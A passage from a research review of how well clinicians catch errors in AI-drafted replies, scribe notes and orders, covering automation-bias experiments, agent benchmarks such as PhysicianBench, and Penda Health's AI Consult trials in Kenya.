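The countdown did not make wrong reversals more frequent, as there were 19 with it and 19 without. It seemed to make them worse, with final estimates in these cases off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference is tentative because there were so few cases. The evidence that experts relied more on the AI when rushed is stronger because it draws on nearly all the assessments. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight of the AI's prediction was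 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had felt confident when working alone. But the more confident experts felt in an estimate made with the AI, the more they had usually moved toward the AI's number. As with the Czech trainees who read heart tracings, confidence was a poor guide to which cases needed rechecking.

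### Evidence from patients who recover

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors notice a faulty AI system after seeing enough patients do better or worse than it predicted. In two experiments, 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Recovery did not depend on the AI's labels.

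In the experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. Physicians gave it to 89% of patients with the "high" label but only 56% of those with the "low" label. Each physician thus treated about ten fewer patients in the "low" group than in the "high" group, and about five more patients in the "low" group stayed ill as a result. On a scale from 0 to 100, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, while the correct rating for both was 50.

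In the other experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero for both. They did not notice that the labels were wrong or that the drug was useless, although their screens had shown every outcome they needed to work this out.

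It was fairly reasonable for the physicians to defer to the AI in this setting. The disease was invented, so they had no prior knowledge of it, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. They probably assumed that it had. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been sensible at the start, but argue that 60 outcomes should at least have changed the physicians' opinion of the drug. In the experiment with the working drug, the researchers also measured the physicians' attitudes to AI and found that they had no significant effect on how the physicians treated patients.

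The results also bear on Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels that were not presented as an AI's work. The participants had different training, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that an authoritative label can mislead people even when it is not presented as coming from an AI.

The experiments cast doubt on the hope that clinicians will discover a clinical AI agent's systematic errors just by working with it. Conditions were unusually favorable for learning, because each outcome arrived immediately and concerned the same disease. A doctor who approves an agent's blood-pressure prescriptions may wait months to see their effects and may never learn what happened to some of the patients.

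### An experiment in which doctors held firm

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a dermatology experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that nearly 800 participants, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that could explain its reasoning in plain language. When the tool was wrong, these explanations lowered the public's accuracy by about 21%, but the physicians' accuracy held steady. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* likewise reports that incorrect assistance did not mislead the clinicians.

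Physicians' accuracy also improved with the tool, by 25.8% when it gave only a prediction and by 17.7% when it added an explanation, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant, but the explanations did help physicians judge when they themselves were likely to be right.

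Orson Xu, who led the research, thinks experienced doctors can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. Medical students in the experiment deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did. This would also explain why the physicians in Vinas's experiments did so badly, since they had no relevant knowledge to test the labels against. It fits Chanda's results less well, because her participants were mostly specialists answering questions in their own field, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA disagreed. The difference may be that a passage from a guideline carries more authority than a chatbot's description of a rash.

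The physicians resisted the AI's suggestion less when they saw it before forming their own opinion, and they deferred to it most when it also came with an explanation. This matters for agents that draft messages and orders, because the clinician usually sees the draft before forming an opinion.

### Comparing the effects

The effects of wrong advice vary greatly between experiments, partly because researchers compared them with different things.

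| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Result with wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 vignettes | 76% of final diagnoses right, over all six vignettes | 91% without planted errors |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 decisions | 34% right | 52% for the same decisions before the advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | 20% to 46% right, depending on experience | 80% to 82% when the suggestion was right |
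| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased in 3 of 6 vignettes | 62% right | 73% without AI |
| Rosbach and colleagues | About half of images | 7% of all assessments wrongly reversed | Experts' own estimates two weeks earlier |

Doctors scored 18 percentage points lower with wrong advice than unaided in Chanda's experiment, and 11 points lower in Jabbour's. Qazi and Dratsch compared wrong advice with good advice, which makes the loss look bigger. Measured that way, Jabbour's 11-point loss would be 14 points.

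The table doesn't show whether rare errors are harder to catch. CORA was wrong least often, and its errors lowered performance more than those of Jabbour's biased model, but the tasks, participants and scoring all differed. As in the earlier experiments on alerts and heart tracings, nobody varied the error rate while keeping everything else the same.

The AI's error rate seems to affect whether its assistance is worthwhile overall. Rosbach's system was inaccurate on about half the images, and by following it, experts introduced 38 errors at the threshold and corrected 29. CORA was wrong in one decision out of eight, and physicians using it corrected nearly five answers for each one they changed from right to wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear doctors using an accurate system corrected 384 diagnoses and changed 46 from right to wrong, a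 ratio of about eight to one. In 33 of those 46 cases, the doctor's initial diagnosis matched the AI's prediction, so the doctor can't have changed it by deferring to a conflicting recommendation.

Experience helps in most of the imaging studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulges in the arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without AI and only seven normal with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal either way. Experience protected doctors less reliably in other studies. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists still got most of the misleading cases wrong, and among the intensive care doctors who chose drug doses, experience did not correlate with how they responded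 to AI.

Experience can also make doctors reject good advice. When the ear doctors disagreed with the AI, professors accepted its recommendation 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents. Accepting it led to the right diagnosis in 96% of cases, so the professors probably missed some correct diagnoses by rejecting it.

The evidence on time pressure is thinner. Rosbach's countdown increased reliance on the AI but not the number of wrong reversals, and the heavier workload in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had no significant effect on automation bias. Having plenty of time does not guarantee safety either. Qazi's physicians averaged more than 12 minutes per vignette, much longer than a clinician is likely to spend on a drafted message, and the planted errors still misled many of them.

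### What written cases leave out

Participants in these experiments knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient. Gaube and colleagues list this as a limitation of their X-ray experiment, and *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which reports a similar later experiment, does the same. Real stakes might make doctors check more carefully, but doctors in a clinic also face interruptions, fatigue and waiting patients, and may have less attention to spare than a volunteer reviewing six cases undisturbed. The experiments can't show which influence is stronger.

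Several of the studies also used artificial error rates. Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to analyze, and Qazi and Jabbour made half of the AI-assisted vignettes misleading. A hospital would probably not keep an agent that failed so often. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than a model's own errors. CORA's errors were natural, but they came from Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model that a clinic could run on its own computers. With GPT-5 instead, CORA answered 93.0% of the benchmark questions correctly. Doctors using a stronger model would see fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be harder to recognize.

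The biggest gap in this evidence concerns agents that act. Every participant in these experiments had to give an answer for each case, so no decision could go through by default. A clinician reviewing an agent's work may only have to click to approve a finished order, or the order may take effect unless somebody objects. Experiments on diagnosis also can't show whether a doctor would notice that an agent had messaged the wrong patient, left out a blood test or renewed a drug that a hospital had stopped. To find those errors, a reviewer has to look beyond the recommendation on the screen and work out what the agent should have done.

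## How often AI-drafted messages, notes and orders are wrong, and how often reviewers notice

Clinicians who work with AI agents mostly sign off drafts of replies to patients, visit notes and orders. To judge whether this arrangement is safe, a hospital needs to know how many drafts contain errors and what share of those errors its clinicians catch. Researchers have measured errors in drafts far more thoroughly than catch rates.

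### Replies to patients

Epic, which makes electronic health record software, was among the first companies to use OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) tested similar drafts at a Boston hospital in 2023. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist corrected the cases to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists each wrote their own replies to 26 cases, then edited GPT-4's drafts for the same patients until the drafts were fit to send.

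The oncologists also judged that sending the draft unedited posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. Mistakes about medical facts were a less common cause. These results come from a 2023 model answering messages from invented patients, so they are a poor guide to the error rate of a current product.

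Clinicians prefer drafts from newer systems. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from two hospital-managed systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to spend less effort editing the drafts from the hospital-managed systems. These ratings don't establish that the higher-rated drafts were safer, because a clinician can overlook a mistake in a fluent draft and rate it highly.

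The most direct evidence on catching errors in messages is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which twenty primary care physicians reviewed drafted replies, some with planted errors. The physicians reportedly sent roughly 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. That range is provisional, but if it is right, they caught the errors in at most 55% to 65% of the faulty drafts. The true rate would probably be lower, because a physician can shorten a draft or add a friendly sentence and still leave the error in.

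Chen's oncologists show how this can happen. Their own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. The edited replies were also close to the drafts in content, and differed significantly from the replies the doctors had written themselves. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in for an examination, and more likely to offer education and advice on self-care. Each oncologist had already answered the same patient once, but this doesn't seem to have kept them from anchoring on the draft.

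The drafts also made different doctors' replies to the same patient more alike. Agreement in content scored 0.10 when doctors wrote without a draft and 0.52 when they edited one, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Chen and colleagues count this consistency as a possible benefit, and it is one if the draft is right. But if the draft plays down an urgent symptom, several doctors may give the same bad advice where only one would have before. Their published letter doesn't report how many of the dangerous drafts the oncologists made safe.

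*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafting function and nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a patient wrote about a sore elbow. The AI system drafted a 103-word reply that mentioned a possible X-ray, physical therapy, an upcoming appointment and where to find test results, and the physician sent a 59-word version.

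The evidence on whether AI drafts save clinicians time is mixed. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, which concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would need to write the reply. Both could be true, since the effect depends on how much editing a draft needs. Neither result shows how often reviewers notice errors, because a doctor who discards a draft may have spotted a dangerous error or may just find it quicker to type two lines.

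### Errors in AI-drafted visit notes

AI scribes have had more scrutiny. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18% of these drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

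The physicians also rated, on a six-grade scale, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error in the top two grades. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed. Another left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. A third wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

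The physicians judged drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, without comparing them with a recording. Taylor and colleagues could therefore count only the errors that physicians noticed when looking for them. The real rate was probably higher, particularly for omissions, because a doctor who has forgotten a remark can't tell that it is missing.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memory problem by checking notes against transcripts. The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors playing patients, others came from a collection of American visits, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. An AI model flagged 5,898 possible errors in the notes that it rated important enough to pursue. Two models then tried to refute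 each one, and a third settled disagreements. Of these findings, 618 survived, which the researchers estimate represent about 265 distinct errors.

At least one surviving error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. Wrong content, such as an incorrect dose, made up 33.5% of the findings, invented content 29.3% and omissions 23.1%. Some of the errors could plainly hurt someone:

- A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose.
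- A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor might then withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
- Two of the scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had physically examined the patient.

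The scribes in this audit had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital might have supplied the names and dates they made up. Excluding made-up names and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of the findings as critical, meaning the error could plausibly change treatment or affect safety, but their process had already removed most of the trivial findings.

### Why audits of scribes disagree

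These rates depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox's group had one of the reviewing models check 115 of the notes under a looser instruction, to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. With the same model, notes and transcripts, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians separately reviewed 13 of the important errors that the strict process had rejected and judged all of them genuine, so the figure of one note in three is probably closer to a minimum than to an average.

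This helps explain why published audits differ so much. Omissions were 23.1% of the findings in Fox's audit but between 54% and 86% of errors in the earlier audits that the paper reviews. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites one study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error, and another in which scribes omitted or got wrong 26.3% of key clinical elements. To rank products, a hospital would have to run them all on the same consultations and apply the same standard, rather than compare such numbers across studies.

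Physicians' own notes have errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by an AI scribe company in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The company was evaluating its own product, and the reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note. Even so, the comparison suggests that not every error in an AI draft is one a physician would have avoided.

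Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 AI scribes, many of which had made errors in its own tests. It gave each company that applied two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators read the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one test. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, and a company could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

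These figures are shares of systems, and two recordings are too few to estimate how often any one system fails. The companies also generated the notes on their own premises, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. If any did, their products would make more errors in a clinic than the test suggests.

### What remains after the clinician signs

Companies and hospitals offer reassurance about these errors by saying that a clinician reads the note before signing it. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that this requires reviewers to be good at finding errors and to actually do the review, and that the published evidence establishes neither. Studies of scribes in use have mostly measured time, workload and burnout. According to the paper, nobody has measured whether doctors in training sign accurate notes or catch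 the errors in them.

The available data on clinicians' edits don't measure how often AI drafts are wrong or how often reviewers notice. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions for 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 units of change they identified, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses; some units fell into more than one group. In one typical correction, the AI scribe had written that a patient took "one pump" of an epilepsy drug, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

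Clinicians evidently catch errors, and many of their changes concern facts that matter. But Guo and colleagues selected only notes that clinicians had edited, and compared each draft with the signed version rather than with what people had said in the room. Their method therefore can't detect errors that clinicians left uncorrected.

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 current users of AI scribes reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% corrected a tenth or less. The survey relied on what doctors remembered finding, so it can't show whether the last group had excellent drafts or read them carelessly. More than a third of the users noticed extra errors when several patients or carers were in the room, or when the patient had a complicated history.

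Clinicians usually agree that an error is real when someone points it out. A physician on Fox's team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. Finding an error unprompted in a page of fluent text is much harder. The researchers caution that clinicians may tend to accept whatever an auditor flags, since these two approved nearly everything they saw, including findings that the strict process had rejected.

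AI scribes may also weaken the memory that reviewers depend on. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, notes that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read, and suggests that clinicians who use scribes may recall less about their patients. This matters most when a draft omits something, because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to question it.

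Ontario does not require doctors to confirm in the software that they have checked a note, but the Auditor General of Ontario recommended that it do so. This requirement would stop notes from entering the record without any action by the doctor. However, doctors could confirm notes without reading them, so a record of confirmations would not prove that the notes had been checked.

### Orders and work in the patient record

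Agents that search records and prepare orders can fail in more ways than a scribe, because each step depends on the ones before it. Researchers test them in simulated record systems, so wrong orders don't reach patients. *MedAgentBench* (2025) was the first such test, according to its developers. Clinicians wrote its 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories, and its simulated system holds the records of 100 patients. The agent sends requests through FHIR, a standard format that hospital software uses to exchange data. A typical task is to look up one laboratory value or place one order, such as a potassium dose that depends on the latest blood test.

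When the developers tested 12 models in January 2025, most could do some of the work, but none was ready to serve as a highly reliable agent. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, describes a second version of the test that gives the agent tools for arithmetic and formatting and, after each failure, adds an instruction to help it avoid the same mistake. The 300 tasks come from only ten templates, so a lesson from one failure may help directly with the next task of the same type. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, and an agent is likely to perform worse in a hospital that regularly faces unfamiliar problems than it did on the second version.

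Sources disagree about what counts as success in MedAgentBench. *ClinEnv* (2026) says the test scores the state of the database after the agent has acted. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a test that does not verify the resulting record. The second account is more likely to be right, because two people worked on both PhysicianBench and MedAgentBench. The difference matters because an agent can send a request that looks right and still fail to produce an order that the pharmacy can fill.

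PhysicianBench is harder and closer to a doctor's job. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice, and a panel of 11 physicians checked the tasks. Each instruction gives the agent its role, the patient, the date and what it has to deliver. The agent can't see the whole record at once and must search for what it needs, which takes an average of 27 steps per task. It then must make a clinical judgment, create the orders and write the documentation.

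The developers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints. For some, a program checks whether the record system contains the right order, with the correct drug, dose and frequency. For others, it compares the agent's reported risk score with the score calculated from the patient's data. A language model grades the reasoning and the written notes against criteria. The main score is the share of tasks that the agent completes fully on a single attempt.

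Liu and colleagues published results for 12 models in May 2026, including these:

| Model | Released | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 27.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 18.7% | 6% |
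| Gemini Pro 3.1 | February 2026 | 6.0% | 3% |

These scores are from spring 2026 and probably understate what current agents can do, because companies have released stronger models since then. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), published a month later, reached a similar judgment with a different test, finding even the strongest models far from reliable. The agents had to interpret a doctor's vague requests, use the record system and question a simulated patient who gave ambiguous answers.

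The agent could score 46% even if most of its orders were right, because a task has 6.7 checkpoints on average and the agent must pass all of them. If an agent passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, and failures were independent, it would complete only about 46% of the tasks. Failures do affect one another, but the calculation explains how an agent can do most steps well and still leave something wrong in half of its cases. This is awkward for a reviewer, who will see a lot of good work around each error.

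The types of failure are more worrying than the score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When the failure involved an order, the agent had usually described the correct action in its note but never created the order. A doctor who reads such a note will find a sensible plan, approve it and assume that the blood test it mentions has been ordered. To catch the error, the doctor has to compare the note with the list of orders, which is the sort of clerical check that people buy an agent to avoid.

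Some errors contradicted the patient's record. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a certain kind of stomach medicine when the record listed one. GPT-5.5 did better partly because it searched more, averaging 42 steps per task compared with 25 for Opus 4.6. The log of those searches could help a reviewer quickly see, for example, that the agent had chosen a dose without opening the kidney results.

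Neither benchmark has a clinician review the agent's work before it enters the record, so neither measures how often reviewers catch errors. Liu and colleagues plan to run tests with simulated physicians. The nearest comparison is the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which students chose the drugs themselves and had only a simple alert to rely on. A doctor who approves a finished order has done less of the thinking than those students, but has more training and, if the agent provides one, a written justification to check. It isn't obvious whether the doctor or the students would miss more errors.

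### Why edit rates and review times are weak measures of vigilance

Hospitals can easily collect two other numbers, the share of each draft that clinicians change and the time they spend on it, but neither reliably measures how carefully clinicians review. In the Davis pilot, the three ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 of the drafts they assessed a perfect score. Yet in the notes with editing data from that specialty, the typical draft had 34% of its words changed, compared with about 8% for family doctors. The specialists were presumably rewriting good drafts to suit their own style.

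Across the pilot, physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed, but left only 14.9% of notes unedited. These percentages come from different samples of notes, but if the samples are comparable, physicians edited at least half of all notes despite finding nothing wrong with them. The average share of words that individual physicians changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, far too widely for differences in the drafts to explain.

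A doctor can also edit a draft and still miss a serious error. Suppose a draft misspells the patient's name and omits an allergy, and the doctor corrects only the name before signing. The software records the note as edited, and a manager looking at a dashboard takes that as evidence of careful review. Omissions distort the measure most, because edit counts don't include the words the doctor should have added.

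Low edit rates are equally hard to interpret, because doctors change less both when the scribe improves and when they grow tired of checking. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of notes that doctors edit heavily or leave alone, since a trend in either may be an early sign that vigilance is changing. That seems reasonable as an alarm, but if a physician's share of unedited notes jumps from 15% to 60% in a month, somebody still has to compare a few of the signed notes with recordings to find out why.

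Review time is also ambiguous. A doctor may spend four minutes on a draft because it is confusing or because a phone call interrupted the review. Qazi's trial showed that a long review isn't necessarily a good one. Hospitals usually buy the software to save time, and AHRQ notes the irony that clinicians may have to review less carefully to get the promised benefit.

Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted scribes saved an average of 13 minutes of record work per eight scheduled hours. Doctors in training saved 94 minutes. Much of that saving may be harmless, because trainees write a lot of notes. But they are also the doctors least able to recognize a subtle error, and the time data can't show how much of the 94 minutes they would otherwise have spent checking facts.

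To measure directly how often reviewers notice errors, researchers need their own way of knowing what the errors are. They can plant errors in drafts, or check signed notes against transcripts and count the errors that remain. Raka and colleagues propose using planted errors in training and asking trainees to estimate how many they caught before they are told the answer. This would be worth doing with senior doctors too, because confidence has tracked accuracy poorly in other experiments.

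### Combining an error rate with a catch rate

For now, estimating how many errors get past reviewers requires combining numbers from different studies. Suppose the doctors in a clinic review 1,000 AI-drafted replies, and the drafts are as risky as those the oncologists in Chen's study judged in 2023. About 71 would pose a risk of severe harm if sent unchanged. Swedish primary care doctors corrected 60% of the wrong computer readings of heart tracings in their patients' records. At that rate, the clinic's doctors would fix 43 of the 71 dangerous drafts and send the other 28. At the rates reported in Biro's simulation, a similar number, 25 to 32, would go out unedited.

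Both the rate of dangerous drafts and the share that doctors catch could easily be wrong for a particular clinic. A current model should produce fewer dangerous drafts than GPT-4 did, and at a rate of 1% the doctors would send four instead of 28. Reading a heart tracing is a different skill from noticing that a reply plays down a symptom. A doctor who knows the patient may catch more than 60% of dangerous drafts, and one clearing a hundred messages after work may catch far fewer. With 71 dangerous drafts, doctors would miss seven at a catch rate of 90% and 50 at a catch rate of 30%, though the clinic's edit log might look much the same in either case.

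## Field trials, incident reports and long-term effects on skill

Researchers have to follow real patients to find out whether they end up better or worse, because error rates and catch rates do not measure this. Several groups have done so at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. A language model checks the officers' notes and decisions as they work.

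### How Penda's checker works

AI Consult is a clinical decision support tool and not an agent, because it takes no steps of its own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. Each time a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

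An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it. Penda's quality team scored 100 cases from that version and found no unsafe responses. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 is far below 1%, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

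Of the harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes, so clinicians kept out at most 42%. This figure may overstate how often they recognized harmful advice. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, so some harmful advice may have stayed out only because they ignored the tool.

### The 2025 comparison

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The trial covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. From March onward, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

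These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Together, the two figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, a real improvement that still left most of the errors in place.

The raters saw only the records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in history-taking errors, may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

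In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. A difference this small could be due to chance, and Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients.

Clinicians started heeding the warnings only after Penda stepped in. The software also ran in the background, with its warnings hidden, for the group without the tool, so Penda could compare how many visits in each group ended with a red warning unresolved. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then sped up the software, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others. Care also took longer with the tool, typically 16.4 minutes per visit compared with 13.0 without it.

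### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of an almost identical version, AI Consult 2.0. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

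Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the mix of clinics was so different in the two groups. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

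The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could not distinguish a modest benefit from none. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. Six patients died during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths to the tool. As in the earlier study, the records looked better with AI Consult, and physicians were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the medical reference service Epocrates that turning such gains into measurable benefit for patients is much harder.

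One reason may be that clinicians often disregarded good advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%. The trial, unlike Penda's earlier rollout, added no incentives to use the tool, so its results are closer to what a clinic would get by simply switching it on.

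Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope, so the tool's trial at Penda is a rare test of software without device certification. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback. A clinic with weaker care might therefore gain more from AI Consult, though it might also lack the staff to run it properly.

### Interrupting a clinician versus asking for approval

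AI Consult alerts clinicians to possible mistakes after they have made a decision. If the model misses a mistake, or the clinician dismisses a correct alert, the patient gets the care the clinician would have given without it. An agent that drafts orders acts before the clinician does, so its mistakes reach the patient unless the clinician notices them. A clinician who clicks through every screen without reading gets no benefit from AI Consult, but with the drafting agent, that clinician approves every wrong order.

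AI Consult can still do harm in two ways. Clinicians may follow one of the few unsafe alerts, which is a commission error, or they may work less carefully because they expect the software to warn them. Penda added a green check mark because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, but a check mark is easily mistaken for approval. The raters found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. The color is informative, but a clinician who relaxes on seeing green will miss many errors, much as the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment missed dangerous drugs when the alert system gave no warning.

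Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Reviewing drafts before anyone has told the patient anything avoids this problem.

Penda's two studies from 2025 support using a model to check clinicians' work, but they are not evidence that clinicians can reliably check a model's work. In the records from 2024, more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes, which suggests that clinicians often can't do this.

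### Whether doctors lose skill

Oversight also depends on clinicians staying skilled at the task the AI has taken over. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen.

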